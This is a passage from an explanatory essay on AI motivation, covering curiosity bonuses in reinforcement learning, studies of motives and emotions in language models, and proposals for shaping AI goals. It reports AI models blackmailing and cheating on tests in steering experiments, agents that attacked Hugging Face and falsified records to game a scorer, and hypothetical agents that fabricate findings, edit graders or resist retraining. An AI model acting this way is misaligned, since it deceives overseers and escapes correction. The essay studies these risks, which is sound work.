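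The proof relies on most of the terms cancelling out. With γ below 1 and potentials that stay within limits, the bonuses over an endless run add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

This total depends only on where the agent started. Since no action can change it, the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the programmer can assume more about the task.

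Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a bonus of this form has the same effect on learning as giving the agent different initial estimates of what its actions are worth. Experience can then correct those estimates.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses do not have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they can lead an agent to favour novelty over finishing its task. One remedy is to shrink the bonus as training goes on, which the formula in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes as an option. Another is to convert the bonus into a potential.

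Lidayan and colleagues do this by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different rooms it has seen. With γ at 0.99, finding a fifth room earns 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95 points. Every later step without a new room loses 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05 points. With discounting, those losses add up to 4.95 points, for a total of −4. An agent that stopped at four rooms would lose 0.04 points at every step, which also adds up to −4. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to explore straight away, but the agent gains nothing in the long run by exploring just for the bonus.

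They proved that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, an agent cannot settle on behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) tested related conversions in two small grid worlds. The conversions kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made training faster. The paper's guarantee does not cover most empowerment bonuses, because it requires a bonus that does not depend on what the agent does later.

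### How a reward could become a goal

These theorems are about which policy earns the most reward. They do not establish what a trained system will want, which researchers understand much less well.

A curiosity bonus could leave a lasting drive because the code that computes it runs only during training. When developers switch it off and stop changing the agent's parameters, the agent will still do whatever the bonus taught it. If they keep training without the bonus, useless exploration will earn less reward than other behaviour and should become rarer, but only in the kinds of situations that the training includes.

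A taste for information could also develop without any bonus. In the X-ray example, if every X-ray in training costs less than 4 points, the calculating agent and the curious agent behave identically and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the calculating agent averages 10.8 points and the curious agent 10.35. Training then favours the calculating agent, but its advantage is only about 4%, which chance differences between runs could easily hide.

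Humans are the best-known case of a useful strategy turning into a goal. Evolution favoured curiosity because it was useful, yet people want to know about distant galaxies that will never affect them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may mix instrumental strategies into their final goals in a similar way. They also imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because such a preference once helped it with a goal it no longer has.

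The comparison with evolution gives some reason to think an AI could come to want novelty for its own sake, but it does not show how likely this is. Curiosity evolved in animals that could not work out how useful information would be. A language model may learn to reason about the uses of information during the same training that rewards it for investigating, so it may have less need for a separate drive to seek novelty.

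The X-ray prices suggest that developers could make such a drive less likely by including many training tasks in which seeking out interesting information lowers the score overall. This would not rule the drive out, because an agent could learn to ignore such information in those tasks and still value it elsewhere.

### Would an agent remove the drive or protect it?

An AI able to change itself might not keep the drives that training gave it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation, since almost any agent with limited resources has a reason not to waste them.

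Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes goal-content integrity, which means preserving one's present goals. This suggests that an AI trained for other goals would not come to want novelty for its own sake. Omohundro likewise predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for a theoretical agent that can rewrite its own program. It cites Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its goals only if it can prove that the change would serve its present goals.

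The prediction that applies depends on whether discovery is one of the agent's final goals. Suppose an AI with a curiosity drive would make 90 titanium cubes and 10 discoveries, while without the drive it would make 100 cubes and just the 2 discoveries that help it make cubes. If it values only cubes, it should remove the drive, because it would make 10 more cubes without it. If it values a cube at 1 point and a discovery at 3, it should keep the drive and stop anyone else from removing it, because it would get 90 + 30 = 120 points with the drive and only 100 + 6 = 106 without it.

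Both results assume that the agent judges the future by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent does this and also anticipates the consequences of its changes. If an agent instead judged each future by the goals it would have in that future, it could make its goals very easy to satisfy, for example by coming to find blank walls fascinating. "Harmless" here means that the agent doesn't drift away from its goals, which could still be bad for people.

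A trained mind may also be less consistent than the minds in these models. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in humans the impulse to investigate is separate from the mechanism that approves of it. For example, a driver who slows down to stare at a crash may be ashamed of wanting to look. If an AI had an urge to investigate that its other goals did not support, it might remove that urge, even if it acted on the urge every day.

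All this makes it harder to follow Byrnes's suggestion of switching curiosity off later. Deleting the bonus from the code would not remove a liking for discovery that the AI had already learned. If that liking had become a final goal, an AI clever enough to manage without curiosity might also be able to resist retraining. Removing the drive earlier would be easier, but by Byrnes's argument the AI would still need it then.

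### The danger of exploring as a means

An AI that explores only to do its task better may still be unsafe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore to earn more reward and that meet a demanding standard called asymptotic optimality. Such an agent must eventually do as well, in any computable world, as any agent could from the position it has reached.

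They proved that an agent which fully meets this standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost a great deal of its power to act. The argument runs:

1. However often the agent has tried something without success, there is a possible world in which one more attempt would bring it the highest reward forever.
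2. To do well in every possible world, the agent cannot ignore that one, so it has to keep trying everything.
3. If some course of action has at least a small probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero.

If ε is 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The proof assumes that the real world never offers the agent near-perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found them could stop looking. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

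No real system has to meet this standard, and the theorem does not cover an agent that explores only when the expected benefit justifies it. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent, with a discount factor of 0.9. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other may start giving 1 at some unknown time, or may never give anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, trying the uncertain lever once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing, any later attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it should stop trying, and it would never find out if the lever started giving rewards at step 150.

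Such an agent can protect itself by not exploring when the risk is too high, but it weighs only the losses it cares about. If it gives no weight to other people's exposure to radiation, it will buy a 3-point X-ray even when someone is standing in the beam. An agent that explores purely as a means can therefore still be dangerous to people.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor and hands over control less and less. In a small simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents they tested. The version in the proofs needs more computing power than any real machine has. Mentee's exploration is also only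 as safe as the mentor's choices.

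## Do today's language models have motives that human psychology can describe?

The agents in these proofs have goals that a researcher wrote down as a formula. Nobody writes down the goals of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so researchers have to infer them from what the model writes, what it chooses and what goes on inside it.

It is hard to say whether human motives carry over to language models. The models have none of the evolutionary history that gave animals their drives, but they learned most of what they know by predicting human writing, in which people often describe what they want, fear and wonder about.

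### Learning to play a character

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a vast amount of text and estimates, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. The training code then gives it a penalty, in bits, of

−log₂ P(the word that came next),

and adjusts its parameters to make the penalty smaller. Suppose a story reads "She knew the box held nothing she needed, but she lifted the lid to", and the next word is "look". A model that gave "look" a probability of 1/32 gets a penalty of 5 bits, while one that gave it a probability of 1/2 gets a penalty of 1. Knowing that people open boxes out of curiosity makes a model better at prediction, whether or not the model is curious about anything.

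*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about emotions. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks people's feelings will predict their words better.

In post-training, developers teach the model to write the replies of a particular character, usually an AI assistant. Anthropic calls its character Claude. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. Developers decide that the assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, but they cannot specify how it should behave in every situation. The model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

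The character is not the same thing as the model. The model that writes Claude's replies can also write the dialogue of a thief or a bored teenager. So if an assistant asks to see inside a sealed box that has nothing to do with its work, there are at least three ways to understand the request:

- The model learned human patterns. It picked up the way curiosity works in people, and this now shapes what it does, much as curiosity would in a person.
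- The model is playing a part. The assistant is a curious character, but the mechanism that produces its lines has no interest in the box and would write a bored character just as readily.
- The model has no stable motive. It happened to ask this time, and a slightly different wording would have produced a different answer.

These readings lead to different predictions. If the model learned human patterns, facts about people should predict its behaviour even in situations it wasn't trained for. If it is playing a part, its curiosity should change with the character. If it has no stable motive, its choices should change when the order of the options changes. One model could easily fit different readings in different areas. Playing a part can also have real consequences, since a model playing a desperate assistant can send a real threat if it has access to an email account.

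What a model says in conversation is weak evidence about its motives. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that until recently only people could keep up a varied, coherent conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. It no longer is, because language models can hold such conversations too. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in text without enough evidence, as people see faces in clouds. A model may write "I'd love to know what's in there" simply because people write such things. The more useful studies compare a model's words with its choices, or change something inside the model and observe the effect.

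### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues compiled 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining computer code to counting to a billion, and asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each one, from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old.

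The ratings were fairly consistent. When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 on average and usually differed by about 5 points, though Llama's differed by about 16. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, with coding tasks scoring high and repetitive ones low.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 1,500 random pairs of tasks, each offered twice, and told them to pick one task from each pair and do it. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it picked a different task the second time, there was no reliable difference between the ratings. This is better evidence than the ratings alone, because the models made their choices in new conversations, with no record of their earlier answers. But it would be stronger if the models had done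 the tasks they picked, and the researchers stopped each model as soon as it had chosen.

The models also did better work on tasks they had rated highly. Another language model graded the work, and its overall grades correlated with the ratings at 0.33 to 0.41. The ratings therefore accounted for about 11% to 17% of the variation in the grades, which Nahum and colleagues say is comparable to results for people.

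Ability may explain part of this link. Some of the tasks were impossible for a language model, such as physical actions, and some raised legal or ethical problems. A model could rate those tasks low and answer them badly without having anything like a motive. The researchers also asked for ratings of particular feelings. Ratings of interest, challenge and value grouped together as a "want" factor, while ratings of mastery and fear formed an "able" factor. The two factors were closely related and both helped predict overall motivation, so the ratings seem to mix wanting to do a task with being able to do it.

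Nahum and colleagues then tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence before the task. In one version, they promised a $1,000 reward. In another, they warned that the task was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard". The encouraging versions raised the ratings and the discouraging ones lowered them. Models also chose a task more often when it came with a promise of money or a threat of punishment, and avoided a task described as futile.

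The effects on the work were less consistent. Discouragement reliably led to shorter and worse answers, but encouragement helped only some models some of the time. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it, which resembles loss aversion in people.

A person works harder for $1,000 because they can spend it, but a language model has no bank account and nobody was going to pay it. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from human writing that people try harder for money, and behaves accordingly. That supports the first reading, since human psychology predicts the effect even though the usual reason is missing. The result for discouragement is harder to interpret, because telling a model that trying hard is pointless comes close to instructing it not to try. An experimenter could separate discouragement from instruction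 by telling the model that its answer will make no difference and asking for its best work anyway.

A comparison with human opinion also suggests that models' reported motivation draws on people's. The researchers asked 162 people to judge 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical human would be, and others did the same for a typical AI system. The two sets of estimates were not reliably correlated, yet the models' own ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the estimates for humans and 0.39 with those for AI systems. People expected humans to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be. The models, which could not do this work, rated themselves as highly motivated to do it.

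Nahum and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models learn human motivation from ordinary text and that later training brings them closer to what people expect of an AI. They conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but do not claim that it exists as an internal state. The ratings help predict what a model will choose. However, Murayama and Jach's objection to the need for competence also applies here, because naming a pattern in behaviour does not identify what produces it.

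*The Missing Drive*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asks what could do the job of intrinsic motivation in a language model. It starts from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's theory that creative work requires skill in the subject, creative ways of thinking and intrinsic motivation. It then proposes five substitutes for the last of these:

- a prompt that gives the model a creative persona and intention;
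- a structured method that keeps it working on the problem;
- discussion among several models, in place of social motivation;
- training that rewards creativity;
- fewer outside constraints, since training on human approval may suppress creativity in the way that Amabile's theory predicts for outside pressure on people.

The paper offers experimental evidence for three of the five. Even if all five make a model's work more creative, they do not give it the kind of motive that someone who paints for pleasure has. That person will usually go on painting when nobody asks them to, while a model that is creative because its prompt says so may stop when the prompt changes.

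### How stable are a model's preferences?

If a model prefers one option to another, its choice should stay the same when the question changes trivially. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested this in 30 models by offering them a short-term option and a long-term one, then swapping the order. Several families of models often changed their answer, especially when the time involved was between one and five years. If the order is balanced across trials, a model that always picks the first option will pick each one half the time, and will appear to value the present and the future equally even though it chose only by position.

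The researchers also described the same choice in eight settings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between settings, while others' hardly changed. The stability of preferences therefore depends on the model and the question, and it would be wrong to say that no language model has stable preferences.

A larger study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. Models ranked 50 outcomes of different kinds in mostly the same order across contexts, but how much more they valued one outcome than another changed by large factors. For example, a model might rank a life above a bicycle in every context, but treat the life as worth a thousand bicycles in one and fifty in another. The study also found widespread changes in how models ranked 15 countries on six traits. It describes a model's preferences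 as a family of stances that depend on the context.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in longer ones. A questionnaire that asks for one-word replies may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a model will give in a long conversation.

Some of this apparent inconsistency could come from a model playing different parts consistently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with the choices they make in specific situations. In one example, a model chose a physically attractive partner for a man and a financially successful one for a woman. It may only have been predicting, from a stereotype, what each person would want. To learn what the assistant itself prefers, a researcher has to ask about its own choices and keep the character the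 same. Even that may not produce an answer, since Claude's replies to the study's general questions were so often neutral that the researchers could not work out which principles it followed.

People are inconsistent too. For example, a shopper's choices can depend on how a shop arranges its shelves. So if a model occasionally changes its choice when the options swap places, that would not show that it has no motives. But if it does so more than half the time, its choices are no evidence that it prefers either option.

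### Changing the emotions inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the most capable models when they began. They wanted to find out whether it represented emotions internally and whether those representations affected what it did. Their method had four main steps:

1. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each.
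2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer of the network is a long list of numbers.
3. For each emotion they averaged these lists and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.
4. To test what a vector does, they added some of it to the model's activity while the model was working, a technique called steering.

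In simplified form, steering replaces the activity *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α · *N* · *v*,

where *v* is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, *N* is the average size of the model's activity and α is the strength. With α at 0.05, the added pattern is 5% as large as the usual activity. A negative α reduces the emotion instead.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, though only a number in the message changed.

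To see whether the vectors affected preferences, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time without steering would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

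Two other experiments tested more serious behaviour. In one, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail. They used an early version of the model because the released one rarely does this. In the other experiment, the model had to write a program to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. It could pass the tests only with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists.

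| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Some details are what one might expect of a person. A moderate amount of anger led to more blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, with fewer signs of moral doubt. Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not depend only on whether the mood was good or bad.

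These patterns are causes by Scarantino's test, because changing them is an effective way to change the behaviour. It is less clear what they represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model could inherit the relations among fear, anger and joy from human text without having emotions of its own. If a model uses its concept of desperation to predict what desperate people do, then strengthening that concept will make it write desperate actions, and this would work equally well for any character, including a thief in a story.

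Better evidence, according to the same paper, would be internal patterns that follow the system's own history and circumstances in a way that human ideas about emotion could not fully explain. Some of Anthropic's observations partly meet this standard. The "desperate" vector became more active each time the model's program failed a test, and less active once the shortcut passed. It also became active when the model detected that it was running low on its text allowance for a long task. But human writing is full of people who fail repeatedly or run out of time, so the model could have learned from it when desperation is appropriate.

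The vectors also differ from a human mood in that they mostly reflect whatever emotion matters for the next few words. When Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' feelings, and they may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no constant activity that stored the assistant's emotional state. A model can use its earlier activity from anywhere in the conversation, so it may not need to store a mood. In Simon's account, by contrast, a bodily need grows until it interrupts whatever the organism is doing. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) therefore asks what it would take for these states to function as emotions do in living things.

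The findings fit a mixture of the first two readings. The emotion vectors come from pretraining, and post-training changes when they are active. Post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, increased the activation of "reflective" and "gloomy" and decreased that of "enthusiastic". Human psychology is useful for predicting the character because the model built the character from human material, but the underlying mechanism can switch from representing one character's emotions to another's within a page. These findings come from one model, studied by the company that made it, and other models may differ.

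### Two tests for curiosity

A model that seems desperate when it fails might also seem curious when it meets something unknown. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models for curiosity, which they define as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or what the model has permission to do. They used two sets of questions:

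- 200 ambiguous requests. The score is the share of requests to which the model responds by asking for clarification.
- 150 multiple-choice questions in which the model can explore some unknown content, but only at a cost to safety. The score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

They averaged the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Curiosity generally scored lower than the other tendencies they measured, such as telling users what they want to hear. The researchers later retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on every tendency that scored above 0.3 and left curiosity out, so its curiosity score was evidently 0.3 or lower. They take the low scores as a sign that models do not explore much beyond their tasks.

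The two sets of questions probably don't measure the same thing. If a user asks for "the best route to Newport", a good assistant will ask which Newport they mean. Even an agent with no curiosity would have reason to ask, because the answer affects what it should do next. Asking is also part of the task, whereas the definition concerns exploring beyond the task. A model might ask for clarification less often because its developers trained it to answer straight away, in which case how often it asks would not indicate how curious it is.

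The questions about unknown content are closer to Nissen's electrified grid, since the model has to take a risk to find out. The average doesn't distinguish taking that risk from asking for clarification. A careful assistant that asks for clarification on 100 of the 200 requests and never takes a risk to explore scores 0.25. A model that never asks for clarification and takes the risk in 75 of the 150 questions gets the same score, though it might be dangerous.

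Even the second set of questions does not distinguish a drive from a role the model is playing. The situation is hypothetical, so the model's answer opens no box and harms nobody. A cautious answer may show only that the assistant is a cautious character, and a reckless one may show that the model treated the scene as an adventure story. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking the model the same questions while it plays several characters. If it kept choosing the unknown content as both an explorer and a weary night watchman, that would point to something beyond the role.

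A model might also seek information because it is following instructions. Models learn to be thorough, and looking into everything is a natural way to do that. An experimenter could rule this out by telling the model to finish as quickly as possible and then offering it costly information that it knows is useless, such as the X-ray of a box already sold. If the model still looked, in many settings, that would be better evidence of a curiosity drive than either set of questions can provide. Developers who use exploration bonuses in training have a particular reason to run this test.

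### What were the agents in the July incident looking for?

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 spent days investigating how a test's scorer worked, though nobody had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

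The best support for this is what the agents already knew. Those with impossible tasks wanted a passing score anyway, and within hours they had found a way to produce the required answers. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Given what the agents believed, a stolen list of answers would have been nearly useless to them, while knowing how the scorer judged their work could have determined whether they passed. The attack also grew out of the agents' existing projects to fool the scorer.

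METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their reasoning. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained passages that the agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude more "desperate", it cheated more often, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

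METR's account fits a search for useful information better than it fits curiosity. Even an agent with no interest in scorers would have reason to find out how the scorer worked if knowing could turn a fail into a pass. The agents' excitement is only weak evidence of curiosity. One of them wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering that it could communicate with the others, but it could have learned the phrase from human writing, and the discovery was useful.

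Some behaviour is harder to explain as a means to an agent's own score. Some agents joined experiments that could make them fail, to learn something that would help the others. Some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but they also had little to gain. The agents may have been pursuing a passing score for the group, playing the part of a loyal team member, or following a habit of cooperation from training. Curiosity could also explain their behaviour, but they passed on what they learned to others who could use it, as one would expect if they wanted the information for the group.

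An agent that wanted only a better score would have no reason to keep studying the scorer once it knew that every agent's score was final. If some agents had kept studying it anyway, curiosity would be a much more plausible explanation.

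## How could unfamiliar motives be predicted and steered?

METR's investigators had to work out after the attack what the agents had wanted. Developers would prefer to know what a system wants before giving it the chance to do damage, and to change its motives if they don't like what they find.

Suppose a company trains a research agent that plans chemistry experiments, has robots carry them out and writes up the results. It starts as a language model trained on human text. In further training, it earns 1 point whenever an automated grader accepts one of its reports as a new and correct finding. The company hopes that the agent will come to want discoveries.

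### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent's intelligence is a poor guide to its goals, but Bostrom describes three other ways to predict them. One is to find out what goal the designers chose, which works if they can reliably give the agent that goal, as they can with a program that has a written-out utility function. The research agent's developers choose only its training data and rewards, and its goals depend on what it learns from them. The developers' intentions still help predict how the agent will behave in the situations they test, because they will keep retraining it until it behaves as they wish in those situations. Their intentions are a much poorer guide to its behavior in situations nobody tested.

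An AI's motives might also be predictable if it inherits them from a human template. Bostrom had in mind a detailed digital copy of someone's brain, and he warned that the copying or later upgrades could corrupt the person's goals. A language model is a much looser copy, because it learns from what people wrote. But Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), gives a reason to take inheritance seriously. Evolution could not make people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are in pretraining, before its developers start shaping its goals, so those concepts can become part of its goals. However, a model could understand honesty without being honest, just as a con artist can.

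If the research agent inherits its motives from its training text, it should resemble the scientists described there. It would be drawn to surprising results, proud of its discoveries and reluctant to fake data. But the same text also describes scientists who wanted fame and some who committed fraud, and we can't predict from inheritance alone which scientists the agent will resemble.

Bostrom's remaining way to predict an agent's behaviour is through its instrumental goals. Whatever the research agent finally wants, more laboratory time, computing power and data would probably help, and so would staying in use. Bostrom expects such predictions to become more useful as agents get more intelligent, because they will better recognise what helps them. He cautions that even if we can predict what an agent will try to get, it may use methods nobody has thought of. The predictions are also weaker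 for agents with short-term goals, since an agent that cares only about today's report has little use for next year's laboratory time. Nor can the company use them to determine whether the reports will be true, which is what it most needs to know.

### Which motives would training favour?

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed an approach that suits trained systems better, called the behavioural selection model. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

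1. List the patterns of thought that could drive the system's behaviour, such as goals or habits.
2. Work out what each pattern would make the system do during training.
3. Estimate how much influence the pattern would have in the deployed system as a result.
4. Expect the patterns that do best on this measure to be the likeliest ones.

For the research agent, this means looking at what the grader rewards in practice. Suppose each genuine finding takes ten days of work and the grader accepts 90% of them, while each fabricated one takes a day and the grader accepts 30%. If an accepted report earns one point, honest work earns 0.09 points a day and fabrication earns 0.3. Training will favour patterns that lead to fabrication, whatever the company intended, unless the grader accepts fewer than 9% of fabricated reports.

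This predicts the behaviour but leaves the motive open. The post distinguishes three kinds of motive that could all produce the highest-scoring behaviour:

- Fitness-seekers want to score well, or to stay in use, for its own sake.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal. They score well in training because this gets them deployed, and deployment gives them more power to pursue that goal.
- Kludges are bundles of smaller aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the reader.

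If the grader is hard to fool, an agent that just wants to know things could score well too. All four agents might hand in much the same reports during training. Two changes after deployment would help to tell them apart:

| What the agent wants | If the company switches the grader off | If the agent finds a way to edit the grader's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| To know the answers | It continues with experiments that interest it | It has no use for this |
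| A high score | It loses its reason to work | It edits them |
| Power, for some other goal | It works for as long as this keeps it in use | It edits them if this helps its plans and nobody is likely to notice |
| A mixture of things that scored well | It keeps producing the same sort of report | It may do nothing, if nothing similar happened in training |

According to the post, it matters a great deal for safety whether an AI wants a high score or has a bundle of aims tuned to its training tasks. A capable agent that wants a high score will look for new ways to get one as they become available. An agent with a bundle of aims is less likely to competently pursue an unprecedented plan.

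The model leaves out some influences that the post treats as important. An AI may reflect on its motives and change them, which could matter more than selection does. Much human motivation also comes from culture, and AIs that remember, keep learning and communicate with one another may develop new motives after deployment. Copies of the research agent that exchanged notes for a year could develop a shared interest in a topic that training never rewarded.

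Selection also cannot favor one motive over another when both score equally well. Inheritance may help determine which one develops, because training can probably build more easily on a motive the model already understands from human text than on one it has never encountered.

### What developers can and cannot test

The company could test the predictions in the table by switching the grader off for a week. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that such tests could help researchers a great deal. Controlled experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics rules out many of them. AI researchers can put one system through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time or alter the training, and see how its behaviour changes. They might eventually develop a psychology of AI with its own concepts, just as people arrived at "extraversion" and "integrity"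 by observing one another.

But nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give an AI a real chance to take control and see whether it does. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It is not always hard to solve, since people can be confident that a close friend would not kill them even if the friend has never had the chance. Several things make it harder with AI:

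- Testers may be unable to judge the behaviour they see, for example whether a difficult chemical finding is real.
- They can't yet recreate some future situations, such as a world with much better technology.
- The AI may behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it.

### Making the motives more human

People can predict one another fairly well, so one strategy is to give AI systems motives like ours. Hewson's kindness drive was a simple attempt at this, and Byrnes works on a more detailed one in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He has in mind a future AI that learns in roughly the way he thinks the brain does, with a reward function that programmers write. He would base part of it on two human drives:

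- Sympathy Reward is positive when the AI thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative when it thinks that the friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward works in the same way when the friend is thinking about the AI. It leads the AI to want people to like it and, in time, to take pride in being honest or helpful.

An AI motivated only by Sympathy Reward would try to maximise pleasure, and might do so by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would counteract this, because it leads to respect for other people's preferences and for social norms.

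Byrnes would leave out of an AI the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. That would remove some human faults, but others come from the same source as human virtues. He traces both norm-following and status-seeking to Approval Reward, and an AI that wanted admiration above all might get it by brainwashing people.

The research agent is close to the AI that Byrnes would most like to build, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. He expects such an AI to admire others who work things out. Approval Reward would then make it want to be an AI they would admire, so it would take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Curiosity competed with concern for people in his burning-house example, but here a similar drive supports a social motive. Training the agent on one person's approval would be riskier, because he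 thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

However, human honesty may depend on the chance of getting caught, and an AI far more powerful than us might see no such chance. Byrnes thinks that pride in being honest can survive without that chance, but only under conditions he has not fully worked out. The AI might also feel sympathy for teddy bears, or none for people. He expects this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse to him.

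Models can also acquire human faults that nobody programmed into them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by imitating human text. This could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, although doing so did not serve the user's goal. A research agent with such loyalty might conceal that another agent had faked its data.

### Accepting strange motives but avoiding grand goals

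Carlsmith's 2025 essay asks whether safe motives have to be human-like at all. It replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central argument he reconstructs like this:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI most wants contains almost nothing that people value.
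3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it wants.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current methods, that is the world we will get.

Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible, though he thinks learning from human text may make AIs less strange than it implies. He also accepts that an AI that optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing worth having. He replies that developers should build AIs that follow instructions, accept correction and refuse to seize power, rather than AIs that optimise the future.

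Refusals of this kind apply to actions, not outcomes. Suppose telling one lie today would save an AI from telling five next week. An AI that wants to minimise its lies will tell today's lie, while an AI that refuses to lie will not, even if it foresees the other five. In the same way, an AI that follows instructions should let people switch it off, even though it will then follow no more instructions.

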